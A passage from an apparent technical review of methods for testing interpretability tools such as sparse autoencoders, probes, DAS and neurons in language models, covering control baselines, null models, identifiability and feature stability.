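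Of the six tests, only the one by Bhalla and colleagues used both kinds of matching, plotting success against edit size and coherence against success. Their examples also suggest that edit size only roughly predicts how much coherence a reply loses. In Gemma's replies about yoga, the SAE edit had a size of 0.9 and its reply scored 6 for coherence, while the probe edit was smaller, at 0.7, but its reply scored lower, at 5. These are single replies, so they don't support a general conclusion about the two methods.

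Two edits of the same total size can still differ in how they spread the change, since one may add a direction at every layer, with a small change at each, while the other makes a large change to features at a single layer. Luo and colleagues therefore also match the layers, by adding the comparison direction only where the SAE acts. They then match the subspace, by projecting that direction onto the span of the decoder directions that the SAE edit uses. This projection has no effect if the edit uses as many linearly independent decoder directions as the space has dimensions, because those directions span the whole space. They also use the same contrast between prompts to build the comparison direction and choose the SAE features, so that neither method gets a better description of the target.

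These rules suit additions and removals better than swaps, whose size depends on the source and base. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the ideal swap moved the hidden vector by 2, and the swap along the mean difference moved it by 5. Shrinking the second edit to a length of 2 would give exactly the right answer, but it would no longer be a swap, because its size would be set by someone who already knew the right size, not by the source and base. It makes more sense to leave a swap's size unchanged, report it, and give the random control the same size.

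### Damage from the SAE itself

If a test doesn't add an SAE's reconstruction error back, the SAE can lose the comparison before any feature is edited. The error lowers the SAE's rank against rotations and added directions, which have no such error. It also distorts the matching of edits by size. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, the error alone was so large that the SAE had no entries among the smaller edits.

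A null edit passes the hidden vector through the SAE without changing any feature, which shows the damage caused by reconstruction error alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues list null edits alongside controls of matched size, naturally occurring replacement values, and measurements of side effects, because each rules out a different explanation. If the reconstruction error is added back, a null edit should change nothing, so it is also a good check on the code.

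### Noise between runs

Chanin's audit showed that several SAE tests can't distinguish similar SAEs in a single run. Small test sets cause the same problem when comparing other methods. If two methods each get about 90% on different sets of 122 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points. Testing both on the same pairs usually reduces the standard error. If the methods' results differ on only 12 of the 122 pairs, it falls to about 2.8 points, but a three-point lead is still weak evidence that one method is better.

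That calculation covers only the variation from sampling test pairs. Results also vary with the random start of training and the wording of the prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a sentiment task on the smaller Gemma 2 where the reported gain was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 with another, each averaged over three runs. Repeating the training with only one template would not have revealed that difference.

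### Selected features against random ones

Every comparison needs random controls, but they are informative only if they resemble the features under test. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind on multiple-choice questions, looking for SAE features that explain why two Gemma 3 models (1 and 4 billion parameters) choose wrong answers.

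They began with 81,304 candidate features that helped predict errors or uncertainty at the question, the options, the final token or the model's own written reasoning. They discarded features that depended too much on the answer's letter, the order of the options, the prompt's format or the topic. From the rest, they kept the 55 whose decoder directions pointed towards the right letter or its strongest rival. On new questions, they set each feature to zero or to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. For the control, they made the same edits to random features that were active on the test questions.

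They measured the margin, which is the model's score for the right letter minus its score for the best wrong one:

| Outcome | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change in margin, question and options | 0.187 | 0.146 |
| Wrong answers corrected, question and options | 0.189% | 0.058% |
| Average size of the change in margin, final token | 0.154 | 0.237 |

The selected features did better on the first two outcomes, with confidence intervals for the differences that excluded zero, and worse on the third. There was no clear difference in how often the edits made a right answer wrong or in how much they changed the right letter's probability. Edits to the selected features at the question and the options corrected 35 answers and made 36 right answers wrong. So the features have some influence on the model's preferences, but editing them did not reduce its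 total number of mistakes.

The random features did not exactly match the selected ones in how often they were active or how large the edits were. After Nourbakhsh and colleagues adjusted for edit size and context, the selected features still changed the margin more than the random ones at the options, but no longer clearly did so at the question or over both together. Part of the original advantage may therefore have come from larger edits.

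Matching the number of features is not enough to make a comparison fair. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, another method for choosing features that predict errors, and gave it the same number of feature tests at the final token. Its edits changed the margin by 1.76 on average, over ten times as much as edits to the selected features. But its typical feature was active in 58% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for both the selected and the random features, and nearly all of its features failed the filter for letters, formats and topics. The HalluSAE edits did not correct detectably more answers than edits to either of the other sets.

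### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, SAEs and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so a finding should be stronger than what the same analysis finds in a system that lacks the proposed mechanism.

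The test is simple. The researcher builds B null versions of the network, runs the entire method on each, and counts how many score at least as high as the real network:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 null runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Each null run has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of features and site. Otherwise only the real result benefits from the search.

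*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* first compares probes on trained models with probes on randomly reinitialised ones. In BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but did not differ significantly at any layer from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment predicted the coordinates of places from the hidden vectors of a small Pythia model. The input vectors for the names alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained layers did clearly better than random ones only towards the end of the network. Guessing is a poor baseline in all three cases, because much of the information a probe uses is already in the words.

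The same reasoning applies to interventions. Researchers usually report interchange accuracy as a single number, even though it comes from a limited sample of pairs and often from a search with a random start. A fully random network wouldn't work as the null under MIB's rule of discarding wrong answers, because it can't do the task and nothing would be left to score. Other options in the paper include reinitialising one block, shuffling the labels, and rotating the hidden vectors at random, some of which take no more compute than one run of the model.

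A comparison of all four kinds of method needs more than one null, because no single null challenges every method. One null is to rotate all the hidden vectors at a site before applying each method, and rotate them back after the edit. Masking on coordinates should then do worse if the original coordinates meant something, and an existing SAE should fail. DAS would be unaffected, because its training can learn the rotation. Arbitrary answers, as in CausalGym's control task, challenge DAS but not a probe.

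A low p-value also doesn't mean an effect is large. With enough test pairs, even DAS's small lead over a random subspace on MIB's country variable would become statistically significant. Reporting the size of the gap with its margin of error is more useful.

### Whether supervision should be equal

The argument for giving each method the same labels is practical. Someone with 144 labelled texts can use them to choose an SAE feature or to compute a mean difference, and wants to know which works better. Once they use labels to choose the feature, the SAE is part of a supervised method, so its unsupervised training doesn't excuse a low score. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend that, for a known property, researchers start with a well-tuned probe that uses the same labels. For controlling output, they recommend trying direct steering directions before spending resources on an SAE dictionary.

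The objection to this test is that it uses an SAE for work that other tools exist to do. SAEs are meant for discovery, whereas a probe or DAS can find only what someone has already named. Judging an SAE by the position of the correct option therefore tests only a small part of its intended use. Lamsiyah and colleagues find SAEs more compelling when one dictionary serves many questions or leads to a discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its demands, because such work generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

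Both arguments seem right, but they concern different uses, and the second doesn't remove the need to test SAEs. If a dictionary contains good features, it should at least reduce the number of labels needed. Picking one of 16,384 features takes 14 bits of information, or 14 yes-or-no answers, while a new direction in Gemma has 2,303 free numbers. SAEs should therefore compare best with other methods when labels are scarce. They showed no such advantage on MIB's simpler multiple-choice task, which has few training questions, although learning a mask takes more data than picking one feature. Running every method with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 labels would settle the matter better than arguing about which number is fair.

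Discovery needs a separate test. Researchers could fix several dictionaries first, then have other people list variables without seeing the dictionaries. Each method would get the same small number of attempts per variable, and its score would be the share of variables for which some feature passes a swap test on new data. A fair comparison would include principal components, ICA, regions and random dictionaries, which also work without labels, and would equalise training data and compute. DAS would still be a useful reference, because it can suggest when a variable is hard for any linear method to find at a given site.

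### A procedure

1. Choose the variables, models and input pairs before looking at any dictionary, and keep some data back for the final scores. MIB does this. Bhalla and colleagues and AxBench chose concepts for which SAE features already existed.

2. Enter a probe, a mean difference, DAS and an SAE, with masking on coordinates as a baseline. Test a probe both with its own weights as the direction to write and with the mean difference in that role. All six tests omit at least one of the four methods.

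3. Give each method the same labelled examples, state what each learns from them, and repeat the comparison with several amounts of data. None of the six ranks its methods at several amounts.

4. Choose the site, the number of dimensions, the features and the strength on validation data, with an equal number of tries for each method. RAVEL omits the separate data when it picks the layer. AxBench does choose its strengths on separate instructions.

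5. Make the same kind of intervention with every method, add the SAE's reconstruction error back, and run a null edit. RAVEL, Bhalla and colleagues, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL leave the error out.

6. Measure the effect on the target, the effect on everything else, and the size of the edit. For additions and removals, compare methods both at equal effect and at equal size, in the same layers. Only Bhalla and colleagues do both. CausalGym omits side effects altogether.

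7. Repeat each intervention with random directions, subspaces or features that match the real ones in number, edit size and how often they are active. Then repeat the whole search on null versions, such as shuffled answers and random dictionaries. RAVEL, Bhalla and colleagues, and AxBench omit the random intervention. CausalGym comes closest to the full step, with a random direction and arbitrary answers.

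8. Train each method from several random starts, test all of them on the same pairs and with several prompt wordings, and report margins of error for the differences between methods. The main results of CausalGym, RAVEL and MIB omit margins of error.

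## Whether internal variables have a right answer

When researchers train an SAE on artificial data, they know the true features because they built the data from them. For a trained language model, "ground truth" can mean the label of the input, a variable in an algorithm a researcher has written down, or a quantity that the network computes and uses.

These can differ. Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers by keeping a rough total and the exact last digit, then choosing the number ending in that digit that is closest to the rough total. For 17 + 25, the rough total might be 40 and the last digit 2, so the network answers 42.

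The input label for the carry is 1 because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, whatever method is used to add the numbers. In the digit-by-digit algorithm, the carry is a variable that affects the tens digit, and setting it to 0 changes the answer to 32. The network uses no such variable. If the source is 30 + 41, which has no carry, a rough total of 70 and a last digit of 1, swapping in its rough total gives 72 and swapping in its last digit gives 41, so neither swap produces 32.

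A linear probe could still read the carry perfectly if the hidden vector also held the last digits of the two inputs, 7 and 5, because the probe would only have to add them and check whether the total exceeded 9. Probe accuracy therefore measures agreement with the label rather than with the algorithm, which is what interchange accuracy measures. Whether high interchange accuracy also shows that the network uses the variable depends on which featurizers we allow.

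### How a featurizer can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that interchange accuracy is uninformative if the featurizer can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some featurizer then gives perfect interchange accuracy, under five assumptions:

1. There are only countably many possible inputs, which is true of texts.
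2. At every layer, different inputs give different hidden vectors.
3. At every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible answer.
4. The network's layers can hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because the final layer may be unable to rank some tokens first, but they cite evidence that language models can produce all their tokens in practice.

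The invented adder shows why the result holds. Suppose the featurizer splits each hidden vector into the carry and a record of everything else, including which numbers the network is adding. A swap can then create the combination "carry 0, adding 17 and 25". No real input produces this combination, so the network's normal behaviour doesn't determine which hidden vector it should map back to. We can choose one that makes the network answer 32, and do the same for every other combination that a swap can create. Each combination needs its own hidden vector, because the featurizer must be invertible. There are enough hidden vectors for this, because the combinations are countable and the space of hidden vectors is uncountable.

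Every swap now gives the answer the digit-by-digit algorithm predicts, although the network still adds using a rough total. The featurizer is a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The full proof builds such a table layer by layer and uses the spare coordinates to carry the record of the input forward.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem shows only that such a featurizer exists. To see whether training finds one, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of featurizer: the model's own coordinates, the orthogonal maps of standard DAS, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but easy to invert.

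The first task used a small network that takes four vectors and computes whether the first two and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With orthogonal maps, interchange accuracy for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The choice of map therefore determines whether the variables seem easier to find early in the network, as they would to a researcher using DAS.

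On an untrained copy of the network, the most complex map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in the best of five runs. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and works out the answer from there, stayed around 50% with every map. Further tests suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm, so the "any algorithm" claim describes what is possible and doesn't guarantee that a given map will learn it.

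The other experiment used the indirect-object task on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, recording whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size. The maps were less accurate on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' hidden vectors had become so alike late in training that the map could no longer extract the information it needed.

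In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% later in training. Orthogonal maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

The untrained models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so these results are stronger than the theorem in one respect. A random network can't compute who received the mango, so the map must compute the answer. The map can read the names from the hidden vector, then write back a vector that the random layers happen to turn into the right name.

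### Linear maps and new inputs

One response is to allow only linear maps, which can't hold an arbitrary lookup table. But a researcher then has to assume that the model stores a variable linearly before looking for it. If the search fails, the model may lack the variable or may store it non-linearly. Either explanation could account for MIB's low scores for the carry in Gemma, and a high score from a very flexible map wouldn't show which is correct.

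How much a linear map misses depends on the kind of non-linearity. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so swapping that two-dimensional subspace can still move the day intact. They also cite Csordás and colleagues, who found recurrent networks that stored sequences in a fundamentally non-linear way. A linear subspace might not separate the variables in those networks at all.

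Linearity isn't a complete safeguard either. In the Pythia experiments, orthogonal maps sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model had on the task itself, so they too may have supplied part of the answer. The dispute over misleading subspaces was also about linear directions.

Another response is to require the map to work on new inputs, since a lookup table has no entries for inputs outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested maps on separate sets of names, interchange accuracy was low on the new names, which is good evidence against those maps. However, the maps in their main experiments had also passed a test on new examples. That ordinary held-out test was too easy, so the result depends on how different the researcher makes the new inputs from the training inputs.

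Generalisation also can't rule out that the map has learned the algorithm itself. With enough varied names, a flexible map might learn to compare names in general and write the right answer into an untrained model. It would pass the test on new names even though the model had not learned the task. Conversely, a map may fail on new names because it had too little training data, even if the model uses the variable.

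Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older debate about probes. A more complex probe predicts a property more accurately, but it may have learned the property from the labels. Researchers proposed penalising complexity or reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, but never agreed on how much complexity a given accuracy should justify.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy gives at least a partial answer for a given map. The eight-layer map scored almost the same on the trained and untrained Pythia models, so its perfect score isn't evidence of what the model learned in training. The orthogonal map's score rose as the model learned. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for this reason, but say they can't formally justify it. The non-linear methods that beat DAS on parts of MIB would need the same comparison before we could attribute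 their gains to the model.

### What an intervention can single out

Restricting the map doesn't make its answer unique. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss this problem using the statistical concept of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence rules out all but one of its possible values. Often the evidence only narrows the possibilities to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available tests can't distinguish.

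They sort claims by the three levels of evidence that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the hidden vectors predict refusal? | Refusal is readable at this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
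| Intervention | Does editing them change refusal? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the mechanism, and whether the edit works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, which edit would have made it refuse? | The edit would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues point out that training an SAE establishes only a sparse way to rebuild the data, though researchers often want to conclude that its features are a unique set of concepts. Likewise, removing a circuit can show that it affects a behaviour, but not that it is the only circuit that would.

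If an edit to a network is specified exactly, a researcher can test a counterfactual claim about it by running the network again on the same prompt with the edit in place. Some researchers describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for edits of this kind. It is harder to test what would have happened if the model had represented the request as harmful, because we first need to know which change to the hidden vector amounts to that.

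Multiple-choice questions provide a simple example of an equivalence class. If every question labels its options A to D in order, the second option is always B, so swaps between such questions can't show whether a subspace holds "second" or "B". MIB includes questions with other labels to separate the two. But other pairs of variables may still always change together.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point about training. Their example is a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Which concepts are identifiable therefore depends on the variation that the researcher can observe or create.

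Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a paper making a causal claim should name the strategy that identifies the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. For example, activation patching (replacing activations during a run) assumes that the edit doesn't open a parallel pathway. Using SAEs assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own features, and using DAS assumes that the search finds a real alignment rather than a statistical artefact.

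Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including those on the indirect-object circuit and Boundless DAS, and the paper by Makelov and colleagues on misleading subspaces. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None fully tested whether its causal claim could be false, although three included a partial test. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness or an ablation effect as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more treated it as support but added caveats. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, distinguished the measure from the causal claim. Both were written to criticise existing methods.

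Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. In a larger audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear. They also agreed on how much a paper disclosed for only 57% of the papers, little better than chance given how often each code was used. The audit of ten papers is better evidence that authors often leave these assumptions unstated, but it isn't evidence about whether the assumptions are true.

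### SAE features and random seeds

If an SAE recovers the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between independent trainings, ignoring the order and sign of the features, as a "bare minimum" requirement. It adds that the feature activities often vary between trainings even where the decoder directions are fairly stable.

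This evidence comes from comparing dictionaries rather than from editing features and running the model, so it is not causal. Two dictionaries could split the same subspace along different directions, and swapping the whole subspace would then have the same effect with either. Instability counts against calling a particular feature the model's own, but editing that feature could still have an effect.

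Peng, Kleinberg and Garg replied in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that unstable SAEs are compatible with a fixed set of true features, which they call atoms. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M. They prove that if all combinations of features occur in sufficient variety, no other dictionary can rebuild every vector exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary must use at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

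Real SAEs are probably much smaller than the full list of atoms and rebuild vectors only approximately. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m most common. A well-trained SAE with m features then recovers every atom for which

p_i ≥ C × T(m)

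where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller tail T(m), so it recovers more atoms and keeps the common ones. The proof assumes that the SAE allows the right number of active features, and that no two atoms always occur together.

The guarantee is weak. If p_i falls with the square of an atom's rank, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to √m, which is 64 for an SAE with 4,096 features, before accounting for the constant. Peng and colleagues found far more stable features than this when they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two models that turn texts into vectors for uses such as search.

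About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger SAEs. Random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine that high, so chance can't explain these matches. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

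The theory also predicts that, as SAEs grow, a broad feature may split into narrow ones and disappear, but should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both. A feature for words beginning with "a" did this in one of the models. In the smallest SAE, it was active on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in the SAE with 2,048 features, because a separate "ab" feature was active instead, and rose back to 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so the limit on active features may cause much of the splitting.

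This weakens one argument in Lin and Liu's paper. They cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that about a third of the features in a larger SAE are missing from a smaller one, and conclude that SAEs don't recover the model's own features. But a smaller SAE has to leave something out, and under the recovery principle it should leave out the rarer atoms. Leask and colleagues' other finding, that features of larger SAEs decompose into simpler ones, is a stronger objection. Peng and colleagues would answer that such features are mixtures of atoms, which a still larger SAE should separate.

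The reply only partly answers Paulo and Belrose. The main tests varied the SAE's size and training text rather than the seed alone. About 30% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs did not persist. The theory explains why common features should be stable but gives no way to tell from a single SAE whether a particular feature is an atom.

The evidence is also not causal, since it consists of matches between dictionaries and measures of how well features detect known categories. An embedding model's vector is its output, so there are no later layers in which to observe the effect of a swap. Peng and colleagues suggest hidden vectors inside a language model as a natural next test.

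The theory has a further limit that matters for causal tests, because the data can determine when a feature is active without determining its direction. Suppose a dictionary has a dog feature with direction a and a golden retriever feature with direction b. The dog feature is active whenever the golden retriever feature is. Peng and colleagues show that replacing b by b − λa, for any positive λ, can give exactly the same vectors if the dog feature becomes more active to compensate. Both dictionaries detect golden retrievers equally well. But adding one unit of the golden retriever feature changes the hidden vector by b in one dictionary and by b − λa in the other, so steering with it may have different effects.

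### The case for neurons

MLP neurons are part of the model itself, whereas SAE features are learned by a second network. Two people who study the same model therefore start from the same neurons, although a model retrained from another seed would have different ones. Researchers moved to SAEs mainly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition, the overlap of features in a space too small to keep them separate.

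Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was largely a misreading. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped establish the original evidence for superposition. That evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

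In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main function. Many apparent exceptions seem to have grown from a common origin. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

These are judgements of what makes neurons active, so they aren't causal evidence about what the neurons do. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. The image experiment changed the network's architecture, so it shows that architecture affects how readable neurons are, not which variables a given network uses.

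In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) added causal tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which supports judging neurons by their strongest activations.

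They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. In an observational test, a judge model used only the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. For a causal test, they removed the neuron, predicted its strong activations from the description, and inserted the predicted values. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The description therefore captures much of what matters about when the neuron is active, but not necessarily what later layers use it for.

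The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons must be kept per token in each of 23 models for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure also left out an expert that is always active in the Qwen model. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% if all neurons are ranked together.

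This evidence is also causal, and it weakens the case for ignoring weak activations in ordinary models. It doesn't show whether each neuron has a single function. A larger model could use more neurons because it uses more concepts at once, each easy to understand.

Other work compares neurons with learned features more directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs and used them to trace circuits. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested neurons against transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer. Keeping only the most active neurons changed the model's predictions less than using a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. The transcoders were better at detecting very specific concepts, such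 as particular pairs of words. The effect on predictions is a causal measure, but it favors neurons because they are parts of the original layer, while a transcoder is a learned substitute.

Whether a neuron has one meaning can also depend on whether we look at its inputs or its outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 that is active on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

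They also switched neurons off and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So even if neurons are the natural units of computation, a variable such as a city's country may be spread over many of them. The invented adder could have neurons that clearly represent its rough total and last digit, but no neuron for the carry a researcher is looking for. A swap test with a mask over MLP neurons, run on MIB's variables alongside DAS and SAE features, would show how well sets of neurons isolate the variables researchers ask about.
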